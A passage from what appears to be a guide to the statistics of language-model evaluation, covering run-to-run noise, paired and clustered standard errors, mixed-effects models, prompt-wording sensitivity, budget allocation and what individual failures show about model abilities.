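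In these paired comparisons, run-to-run noise was usually larger than item-sampling noise. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, its standard error was around twice as large. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times as large. Wang's explanation is that current models are trained on similar data with similar methods, so the same items are hard for them, and pairing removes most of the item noise.

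His measurements compare different models. Run-to-run noise should dominate even more when the comparison is between two wordings given to one model. The exception is a perturbation that lowers scores a lot on some items and little on others, because the drop then varies more across items.

Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to show how much precision an evaluator can gain. The last column below, added to Wang's figures, multiplies the standard error by 2.8 to give the minimum detectable effect, as in the section on power.

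| Analysis | Standard error | Smallest difference with p below 0.05 | Detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

The SWE-bench Verified example shows the same gain on real training data. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between the two versions of the coding model. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.09). Wang then averaged each version's results over five consecutive checkpoints (copies saved during training), which raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.0005). All three analyses used 500 tasks.

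Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough answers, the evaluator can be certain that the second model is better, but must still decide whether one percentage point matters.

### Why repeated answers cannot replace more items

Miller calculates the benefit of repeated answers for a paired comparison on 198 items. He assumes that the item part of the variance is 1/9 and that each condition adds run-to-run variance of 1/6. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is

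2.8 × √((1/9 + 1/6K + 1/6K) / 198).

With one answer per item (K = 1), this gives about 13.2 points, and with ten it gives about 7.5. Both figures use 1/9, the error described in the section on paired tests. With the correct value, 1/12, they are 12.9 and 6.8 points.

With Miller's figures, further repeats can't bring the minimum detectable effect below 6.6 points, because they don't reduce the 1/9. If the evaluator instead spread the same number of answers over 1,980 different items, with one answer per item and condition, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.2 points. Adding items reduces both kinds of noise, while repeats reduce only the variation between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude that, for a fixed number of answers, evaluators should use as many items as possible and repeat only when the items run out.

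That advice assumes that items are free. But a medical question may need a clinician's time, while another answer costs a few cents. If a new item costs as much as R pairs of answers, the most efficient number of answers per item is √(R × v), where v is the ratio of run-to-run variance to item variance. With Miller's assumptions and the corrected item variance, v is 4. If a new item costs as much as 25 pairs of answers, the most efficient number is therefore √(25 × 4) = 10 answers per item.

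The evaluator must then average the answers to each item before calculating the standard error. Treating ten answers to each of 100 items as 1,000 independent results makes the standard error too small. In the example with 90% and 50% items, the score's standard error would come out as 1.4 points instead of 2.4. One formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* contains this mistake, though a later one in the same paper separates the two parts correctly.

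Repeated runs are enough if the claim is only about the items tested. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of noise, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures leave out item-sampling noise, so they apply only to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

### Why lowering the temperature is a poor remedy

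Setting the temperature to zero can turn run-to-run noise into item-sampling noise without reducing the total. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At a temperature of 1, the item part of the variance is 1/12 and the run-to-run part is 1/6. At zero, the model always gets an item right if its chance was above 50%, and otherwise always gets it wrong. This eliminates the run-to-run part but raises the item part to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

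On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run-to-run noise exceeded item-sampling noise at a temperature of 0.8. The reverse was true at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change accuracy. If the chances of a correct answer in Miller's example were spread evenly between one third and 1, lowering the temperature to zero would raise the average score from 67% to 75%. For one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the same change cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, and the standard deviation between runs was still 1.0 point. An evaluator should test at zero if people will use the model at zero, but not to make the results look more stable.

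For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests a better method, which is to use the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score. This removes run-to-run noise without changing the model's behaviour, but it requires access to the probabilities.

Server software that fixes the order of additions makes results reproducible, which helps with finding errors, but it does not make a single run more representative. At a temperature of zero, repeating a run on such a server changes no answers, yet changing a comma in the prompt could still flip an answer that was nearly tied with another. The evaluator might then attribute the flip to the meaning of the change, although any small edit could have caused it.

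### Why flip rates need a control run

If a model answers an item correctly 80% of the time, its answer can flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right between two runs with the same prompt. Each kind of flip has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the item flips 32% of the time. On 100 such items, an evaluator would expect about 32 flips. If the second run used paraphrases and also produced 32 flips, the flip rate would give no evidence that paraphrasing made the answers less stable.

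Run-to-run noise could account for all 14 flips in the example from earlier sections, which had 100 items and 82% accuracy on the originals. Wang found that a simple model of item difficulty fits many benchmarks well. It implies that two runs of the same language model at accuracy a will disagree on a share a(1 − a) of the items, which is about 15% at 82% accuracy. For the agent that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench tasks, the rule gives 22.6%, close to the 22.5% calculated from its standard deviation. Wang notes that the rule fits less well on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance.

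A control run shows how often answers change when the prompt does not. The evaluator runs the original items twice and the perturbed items once, under the same conditions, then compares the flip rate between the two original runs with the flip rate between an original run and the perturbed run. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) did this for the order of answer options and found that reordering changed a closed model's answers about as often as asking again in the same order. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) ran 50 unchanged prompts 30 times each on four model setups before judging the effect of paraphrases. Product recommendations were less reproducible across paraphrases than across reruns, so random variation did not fully explain the paraphrase effect.

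Equal flip rates do not prove that a perturbation is harmless. In the earlier case where a paraphrase lowered accuracy on the harder items from 50% to 38%, the expected flip rate is 34% both between original and paraphrase and between two runs of the originals, even though the paraphrase lowers overall accuracy by 6 points. The evaluator would find the drop by comparing losses with gains. Run-to-run noise produces losses and gains equally often, so on average it creates no drop, and McNemar's test on single answers remains valid.

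If an evaluation keeps only the items that the model got right in a first run, accuracy on those items can only stay the same or fall in a second run, even without a perturbation. For example, a model with an 80% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly would get about 80 right in the first run. In an identical second run, it would get about 16 of those 80 wrong, so its accuracy on them would drop by about 20 points. A control run on the same items, without the perturbation, would reveal this drop.

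In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Comparing an edit with a rerun can show that the edit has some effect, but a claim about gender in particular needs the stricter comparison with a paraphrase.

Yang and colleagues also reanalysed the MedPerturb data, which are used to test how the style of a medical case and the patient's gender affect a model's advice. In 14 of 24 comparisons, changing the style or gender had a larger effect than sampling noise. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase that altered a similar amount of text. This is weak evidence that gender and style don't matter, because there were only 100 cases and the significance threshold was strict, but it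 does show that using reruns as the only baseline would have produced many more positive findings.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Flip rates work for answers that are right or wrong, but a perturbation can also change the content of a longer text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for this that has the control built in. It compares many answers to the original prompt with many answers to the perturbed one:

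1. Sample k answers to each prompt.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the similarity between pairs of answers.
3. Collect the similarities among the original answers, which show how much the model varies anyway, and the similarities between original and perturbed answers.
4. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are.
5. Shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups, repeat steps 3 and 4, and do this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.

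If the perturbation has no effect, the labels "original" and "perturbed" are arbitrary, so the distance under the real labels should be similar to a typical distance under shuffled labels. Shuffling reuses the existing answers, so the test requires no new ones.

In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a medical question. They expected medical roles not to change the answers and other roles to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests with medical roles was significant, and five of the eight with other roles were. For seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests with medical roles were significant, and 6 of 28 with other roles were. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust. This conclusion is too broad, because Llama-3.1-8B changed significantly for three of the four other roles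 and for no medical role, a clearer pattern than GPT-4's.

The test detects changes in meaning, as measured by the chosen similarity score, but does not check whether either answer is correct. A nonsignificant result may only mean that k was too small. Most importantly for a small evaluation, each test covers one prompt. A thousand sampled answers can show that this prompt is sensitive to the change, but they give no information about other prompts.

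### Sampling seeds and training seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. A sampling seed determines which tokens the software picks when a trained model writes an answer. A training seed determines random choices during training, such as the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Repeating an evaluation with new sampling seeds measures how much one model's results vary. Measuring the effect of the training seed requires training the model again with a different seed.

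Repeated sampling is enough to test a claim about a particular released model, such as "this model loses 6 points when questions are paraphrased", because every user has the same trained model. A claim about a training method needs several training runs. If someone trains one model with a new technique and one without it, and the first is more robust, the technique may have helped or the difference may have arisen by chance in training. Collecting more test answers cannot show which explanation is right, because there is only one trained model with the technique and one without it.

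*DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for cheaper comparisons of coding agents, estimates noise by resampling four published outcomes for each task. The paper states that this leaves out variation from training, data and implementation. Kaplan's work on drift in model dispositions, described in the previous section, included a second training run for one condition. Two runs are too few to estimate the variation between training runs, but they somewhat reduce the risk that a result depends on a single seed.

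## Variation between wordings, templates and clusters

Repeated answers to one item cannot replace new items, and variants of one item can only partly replace them. Suppose a template about a baker selling rolls generates 50 problems with different names and numbers. A model will probably get most of the 50 right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it understands the situation. Variants after the first few therefore add little information about how the model handles other problems.

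### Clusters and effective sample size

A group of related items like this is called a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, r, measures how similar results are within clusters. It is 0 if the results for two variants of one template are no more alike than those for two items from different templates, and 1 if all variants of a template get the same result.

The ordinary standard error (SE) ignores this similarity. Miller corrects it by adding a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

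clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of items, s̄ is the average score, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different items in one cluster. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

When every cluster has m items, the sum has n(m − 1) terms, and each one averages r times the variance of a single score. The squared standard error is then larger than the ordinary one by a factor known as the design effect:

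design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. For 100 templates with 50 variants each and a correlation of 0.2 between variants of the same template, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, so the 5,000 items give about as much precision as 463 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.9 points, while the ordinary formula, which assumes independent items, gives 0.6.

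| Templates | Variants of each | Items | Effective sample size (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 278 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 463 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 2,778 |

However many variants the evaluator generates, 100 templates with this correlation can never be worth more than 100/0.2, or 500, independent items.

Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks by dividing the clustered standard error by the ordinary one. The last column below is an addition to his figures and shows the number of items divided by the square of that ratio.

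| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Clustered / ordinary SE | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

These ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so an evaluator cannot safely assume that the correlation from one benchmark applies to another, even one of the same kind. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations with 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions, in which the ratio averaged between 1.4 and 2.1.

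For a robustness test, the relevant correlation is between the drops on related items, not between their scores. This correlation is usually lower because pairing removes much of the shared difficulty, but it can still change a conclusion. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard and found that four had gaps too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. When he treated each of the 14 subjects as a cluster, the number of such pairs rose to six.

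The simplest correction is to average the drops within each template and analyse the averages as if each template were one item. A bootstrap that resamples whole clusters also works. Kaplan used this method in his study of model dispositions, where 180 paraphrased prompts counted as only 30 independent questions. Neither method is reliable with only a few clusters.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

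Wordings create a similar problem, which psychologists studying language recognised decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Herbert Clark made famous in 1973. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and verbs and test many people on them to see whether people perform a task better on nouns than on verbs. One could find a significant advantage for nouns and the other for verbs, because each happened to pick a few easy words of that kind. Both results can be significant because the experimenters' statistics account for the choice of people but not of words.

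Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of generalising from a few chosen wordings to all wordings without allowing for the variation between them. The mistake comes from treating a random effect as fixed. A *fixed effect* has levels that the claim is specifically about, such as "original" and "paraphrased". A *random effect* has levels that stand for a larger population, such as the particular words or people in a study. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which the false positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

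The same factor can be fixed for one claim and random for another. Kotawala's calculation treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as a sample of possible subjects. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better across those 14 can treat them as fixed and does not need the correction for subject clusters.

### One paraphrase per item or one instruction for all

How serious the fallacy is depends on how a study assigns wordings to items. In the worked example, each of the 100 items has its own paraphrase, so an unusually hard or easy paraphrase affects only one item, and these effects mostly cancel out over the whole set. Variation between paraphrases also contributes to the variation in the item differences, so the paired standard error of 3.7 points already includes it. A study like this can support a claim about paraphrases in general, or at least about those that the same writer or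 model would produce. But it cannot show which items are fragile, because another paraphrase of the same item might have given a different result.

Many studies instead change the instruction that accompanies every item, for example from "Answer with one letter" to "Which option is correct?" Any effect of the new instruction then applies to all the items, so adding items doesn't average it out. Suppose that rewording the instruction has no effect on average, but individual instructions raise or lower accuracy with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the flip rate is 14% and the evaluator tests one new instruction on 100 items, a paired test at the 5% level will give a significant result about 13% of the time. This rises to 47% with 1,000 items and 81% with 10,000.

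These significant results correctly show that the one instruction tested changes accuracy a little, but they are false positives for the claim that rewording instructions helps or harms accuracy in general. No statistical method can separate the effect of that instruction from a general effect of rewording when only one new instruction is tested, so the evaluator has to test more instructions or limit the claim to the one tested.

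Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found signs of this problem when they reanalysed GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. Of eight models whose accuracy changed significantly under the original prompt format, five showed no significant change under any of four other formats. Some of the eight would probably have lost significance in a rerun with the original format too, because they were selected for having a significant result the first time.

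*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, prompted models in several languages using translations of the same short phrases. It acknowledges that an apparent effect of a language could therefore come from one particular translation. Separating the two would require a second, independently produced wording in each language.

### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model includes fixed and random effects together, and it can handle designs in which the evaluator tests several wordings on the same items. For right-or-wrong scores the usual choice is a logistic version. Let p be the probability that the model answers item i correctly in wording j, and let x be 0 for an original wording and 1 for a perturbed one. Then

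log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + uᵢ + dᵢx + vⱼ.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The terms on the right are:

- β₀, the log-odds for an average item in an average original wording
- β₁, the average effect of the perturbation, which is what the evaluator wants to know
- uᵢ, how much easier item i is than average
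- dᵢ, how much the effect of the perturbation on item i differs from the average effect
- vⱼ, how much wording j helps or hurts on all items

The β terms are fixed effects, and the other terms are random effects, which the model assumes are normally distributed with mean zero. The software estimates the two β values and the standard deviation of each random effect.

For an average item with accuracies of 82% and 76%, β₀ is 1.52 and β₁ is −0.36. A wording with vⱼ = −0.3 would lower the 76% to 70%. On an easy item with uᵢ = 2, the same β₁ lowers accuracy only from 97.1% to 95.9%. To report a drop in percentage points, the evaluator therefore has to convert the estimates back into probabilities and average them over the items.

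Without uᵢ, the analysis loses the benefit of pairing. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a model to six language models' answers on 1,497 questions, with a random effect for subject but none for question, the standard error of a difference between two language models was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, almost the same as in a paired test. Leaving out vⱼ commits Clark's fallacy, and leaving out dᵢ assumes that the perturbation affects every item equally, which usually makes the standard error of β₁ too small.

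The model can't compensate for having few wordings, however. With five wordings, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between them runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value, even if the individual scores contain no other noise. With three, it runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times. In small or weakly clustered data, the software may also estimate a random effect's variance as exactly zero and then analyze the data as if there were no clusters. This happened in an early version of Mandujano Reyes's simulation, so it is worth checking the estimated variances before trusting the standard errors.

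### How sensitive models are to wording

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its capital letters, spacing or separators, could shift accuracy by up to 76 points (cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026). They recommended that evaluations report the variation across plausible formats (cited in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, 2026). *State of What Art?* (2024) tested thousands of paraphrased instructions and found that a simple rephrasing could drastically change both a model's score and its rank.

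More recent models still show some of this sensitivity. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typos, extra spaces, added personas, paraphrases and other harmless changes to eight benchmarks. On the six multiple-choice ones, the worst change to individual words or characters lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Paraphrases had a much smaller effect. The worst type lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and the open-weight models' scores by at most 1.2, though GPT-5's fell by 5.7. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The small drops are therefore weak evidence of how models would handle questions rephrased by people.

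The *Brittlebench* abstract states that perturbations can account for up to half of a model's performance variance. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of individual right-or-wrong results into differences between items and changes within an item across perturbations. The share due to perturbations can therefore be large even when the overall score barely changes. If a model had an 80% chance of answering any item correctly under any perturbation, its overall score would be about 80% every time, yet nearly all of its variance would count as due to perturbation. Romanou and colleagues call their figure an upper bound because they ran each condition only once, so it includes run-to-run noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises prompt studies in general for taking one answer per prompt, since random variation between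 answers then looks like an effect of the prompt.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used a mixed model to separate these sources of variance. On MMLU, average differences between prompt wordings made up 0.5% of the variance, whereas *Brittlebench* attributes more than half of the variance on the same benchmark to perturbations. The two studies changed the prompts in different ways, but much of the discrepancy comes from how they define the variance due to prompt changes. Messing's 0.5% covers only differences in the overall score between wordings, so it misses items that flip in opposite directions and cancel out.

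Wording can matter even when it accounts for only 0.5% of the variance of a single result. For a model with 80% accuracy, that variance is 0.16, and 0.5% of it corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 points between wordings. On a benchmark of 10,000 items, the ordinary standard error of the score is 0.4 points, so the choice of wording would be a much larger source of uncertainty than the choice of items.

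Messing concludes that reported standard errors are far too small. Kaplan cites a shortfall of 40% to 60%, which matches the April 2026 version of the paper (57% on MMLU and 43% in a test of safety classification). The current version gives 53% to 70%, so the correct standard errors would be about two to three times the reported ones. These figures also reflect factors other than prompt wording. The April figure for MMLU includes variation from the choice of model under test, which is irrelevant to a claim about one named model. In the safety test, three language models judged 141 responses, and their disagreements about particular responses produced 44% of the variance, against about 4% for prompt wording. The shortfall may be smaller for an evaluator who scores answers against a key, because that method doesn't use such judges.

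Adding items does not reduce the variation between wordings or judges. In Messing's simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, 95% intervals based on one prompt and one judge had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the average over all prompts and judges only 78% of the time.

### Sensitivity that comes from scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity may come from how evaluators score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and scored most of the answers in two ways. The conventional method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options in multiple-choice questions, and uses fixed rules to extract answers from the text for open questions. For the alternative, they gave a language model the question, the correct answer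 and the response, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language-model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the correct figure is probably 1.7.) The correlation between model rankings under different templates was 0.30 with the conventional method and 0.92 with the judge. On MATH, where the fixed rules recognised different ways of writing the same answer, both methods gave stable results.

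Messing's MMLU data contain a similar case. One of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before reaching an answer. Messing excluded that prompt. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the score's variance to 70%.

Hua and colleagues conclude that scoring methods may explain more of the reported sensitivity than weaknesses in the models. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy on these benchmarks but weaker for individual answers. When people graded the responses, the result varied across the 12 templates for 27% of questions, and for 48% of the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond. The templates altered only instructions and answer formats, so the study doesn't account for the drops from typos in *Brittlebench*. Formatting failures also remain real failures for a user whose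 software reads only the first letter of each response.

### Why the gap between best and worst prompt grows

Studies often summarise prompt sensitivity as the gap between the best and worst prompt. This gap grows with the number of prompts tried, even if all are equally good. Suppose an evaluator scores ten prompts, each on a separate sample of 100 items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. Each score then has a standard error of 4 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten independent normal values is 3.08 standard deviations, so the best and worst prompts will differ by about 12 points on average.

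| Equally good prompts | Average gap, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 12.3 points |
| 20 | 14.9 points |
| 50 | 18.0 points |
| 100 | 20.1 points |

Using the same 100 items for every prompt reduces the gap between the best and worst prompts, because they share the same easy and hard items. If any two prompts disagree on 14% of items only because of run-to-run noise, the best and worst of ten prompts will still differ by about 8 points on average.

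Chance cannot explain a gap as large as the 76 points that Sclar and colleagues found, but it can explain much of a 10-point gap on a small set. It also affects comparisons between studies, because a study that tries 50 prompts will tend to report more fragility than one that tries five. *Brittlebench* reports the worst perturbation in each category, so its figures also overstate fragility, although its larger benchmarks keep this bias small.

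The standard deviation across prompts is a better summary, since it does not systematically grow with the number of prompts. The evaluator should still subtract the part due to chance. For example, ten prompts, each with its own 100 items, might have scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. If chance alone would produce 4, the estimated standard deviation due to the prompts is √(5² − 4²), or 3 points.

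*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses another measure, the average difference in correctness between all pairs of prompts on the same question. It doesn't grow with the number of prompts either, but run-to-run noise still inflates it. A model with an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, whatever the prompt, would score 0.32, where 0 means perfectly stable.

The same selection effect makes the winning prompt look better than it is. If ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 80% and each is scored on a separate set of 100 items, the top score will average about 86%. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes from one evaluation to the next, especially when the budget is small. An evaluator who wants to report the best or worst prompt should choose it on one half of the items and measure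 its accuracy on the other half.

### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator who can afford a fixed number of answers has to divide them among items, wordings and repeats. If every wording is tested on every item, with n items, W wordings and K answers to each combination, the squared standard error of the average score is

items/n + wordings/W + interaction/(nW) + runs/(nWK),

where each word stands for the variance from that source. The interaction is the part of a wording's effect that differs from item to item. The total number of answers is n × W × K, so for a fixed budget the last term is always the same. Extra repeats use up answers that could have reduced the other three terms.

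Suppose the standard deviations are 30 points between items, 3 between wordings, 14 for the interaction and 22 between runs. Together, these values are consistent with a model that has about 80% accuracy. The table compares five ways to allocate 1,000 answers.

| Items | Wordings | Answers per combination | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 10, each on every item | 1 | 3.3 points |
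| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| 333 | 3, each on every item | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10, each on 100 of the items | 1 | 1.6 points |

The last design is the best because it gets the full benefit of both the items and the wordings. The evaluator assigns one of the ten wordings to each item at random. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark of multi-document tasks, similarly builds its test sets by randomly drawing the prompt wording, the document order and the order of the worked examples.

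Small evaluations rarely have 1,000 items. With only 100, asking each item once in ten wordings is better than asking it ten times in one wording, because each new wording also produces a fresh random answer, which helps average out run-to-run noise. Messing's experiment on MMLU supports this. Once the evaluation had used all 200 available items, more answers to the same prompt did not reduce the error further, but more prompts did, to about half that of the single-prompt design at the same cost. In the safety test, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much and reduced the standard error by only another 3%.

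Measuring a drop requires even more wordings relative to items. If every wording is tested on every item, the best ratio of items to wordings equals the ratio of their variances. For the score in the table, that is 30²/3², or 100 items per wording. In the paraphrase example from the section on repeated runs, the drop had a standard deviation of only 6 points across items. If the standard deviation across wordings is again 3 points, the best ratio is 6²/3², or 4 items per wording.

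These calculations leave out the work of checking that each wording keeps the original meaning. In *State of What Art?*, human reviewers rejected 10% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and 16% for another. A new instruction needs only one check, while separate paraphrases for 100 items need 100. If checking takes a lot of work, sharing a few instructions among all the items may be the better choice, provided the claim is about instructions.

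The evaluator also needs estimates of the variances, which a pilot can provide. Messing found that a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a full run 4.5 times larger. The pilot should include at least two answers to some of its prompts, since otherwise the evaluator cannot separate run-to-run noise from the interaction between items and wordings. If those prompts are the original items, the repeated answers can also serve as a control run.

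## What one failure shows and what it does not

Averaging over runs and wordings makes a measured drop more reliable, but the evaluator still has to decide what claim the drop supports. Robustness studies make at least five kinds of claim, and evidence that establishes one may barely support another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can fail on an altered item | One failure that recurs when the evaluator repeats the prompt, on an item with a sound answer key |
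| The alteration lowers average accuracy | A paired test on items chosen without regard to the results |
| One model is more robust than another | A direct comparison of the two drops on the same items |
| The effect holds for a whole class of alterations | Several alterations that represent the class, each on many items |
| The model lacks an ability | Failures across varied tests of the ability, and evidence against other explanations for them |

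A failure shows that a model can fail, no matter how the tester found the prompt. If a developer says that a model never confuses two drug names, one reproducible confusion refutes the claim. Failures found by searching are weaker evidence about average accuracy, because a tester who searches for them will find more than a typical user would meet.

Comparisons between models often go wrong when the evaluator tests each model separately. Suppose one model loses 12 of 100 items and gains 2, while another loses 11 and gains 3. The exact p-values are 0.013 and 0.057, so only the first drop is significant, but drops of 10 and 8 points are no evidence that the models differ. The comparison is also unfair if the evaluator found the alterations by trial and error on one of the models, because the evaluator kept the ones that broke that model.

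### A small study with large drops

The study by Bedi and colleagues shows how much can be learned from a small set. It replaced the correct option in 68 medical questions with "None of the other answers", and all six models lost accuracy. The paper doesn't give the discordant pairs, but a model can improve only on questions it first got wrong, which limits the possible splits. The last column gives the exact McNemar p-value for the least favourable split.

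| Model | Original, of 68 | Altered, of 68 | Drop in points | Highest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 | 0.21 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 | 0.013 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 | below 0.001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 | below 0.001 |

For five of the six models, 68 questions are enough to show that this alteration lowers accuracy. The paper's text assigns three of the drops to different models than its table does, and its confidence limits are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from 74 questions rather than 68. The larger drops are big enough to show lower accuracy despite these reporting errors.

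The study can also distinguish the largest drop from the smallest. Llama's drop exceeds DeepSeek's by 29 points, which is about 2.6 standard errors even with the least favourable splits, if the two models' changes are independent. The study can't rank models with similar drops, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek, whose 7-point gap is at best about 1.3 standard errors.

The paper's broader conclusions have less support. Bedi and colleagues tested one alteration, yet they draw conclusions about unfamiliar cases in clinics, where a patient with unusual symptoms is quite unlike a multiple-choice option that rejects all the others. They also argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. But a test-taker can often answer the original question by picking the most plausible option, while the altered one requires ruling out every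 other option. Doctors might make mistakes on the altered version too, but none took it for comparison.

### The argument from failure to inability

The step from failures to a missing ability usually follows this argument:

1. A trivial change would not mislead an agent that has the ability.
2. A trivial change misled the model.
3. Therefore, the model lacks the ability.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Its best-known use concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. Psychologists often test this ability in children with false-belief tasks. In an "unexpected contents" task, a bag labeled "chocolate" holds popcorn, and the child predicts what someone who has only read the label will believe is inside. In an "unexpected transfer" task, someone moves an object while another person is away, and the child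 predicts where that person will look for it.

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted a preprint reporting that GPT-3.5 solved theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made four altered versions each of two tasks, one about a labeled bag and one about a cat that is moved. He made the bag transparent, for example, or had the character fill it and write the label herself. In the cat story, he put the cat on top of the containers instead of inside them, or asked about the person who had moved it. Each of the eight stories had two prompts, and GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer on 15 of the 16.

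Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but completely fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, and its 99% score would not show this.

Kosinski then revised his tests. The version in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) has 20 tasks of each kind. Each task includes the false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when he revised the stories and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's fell from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

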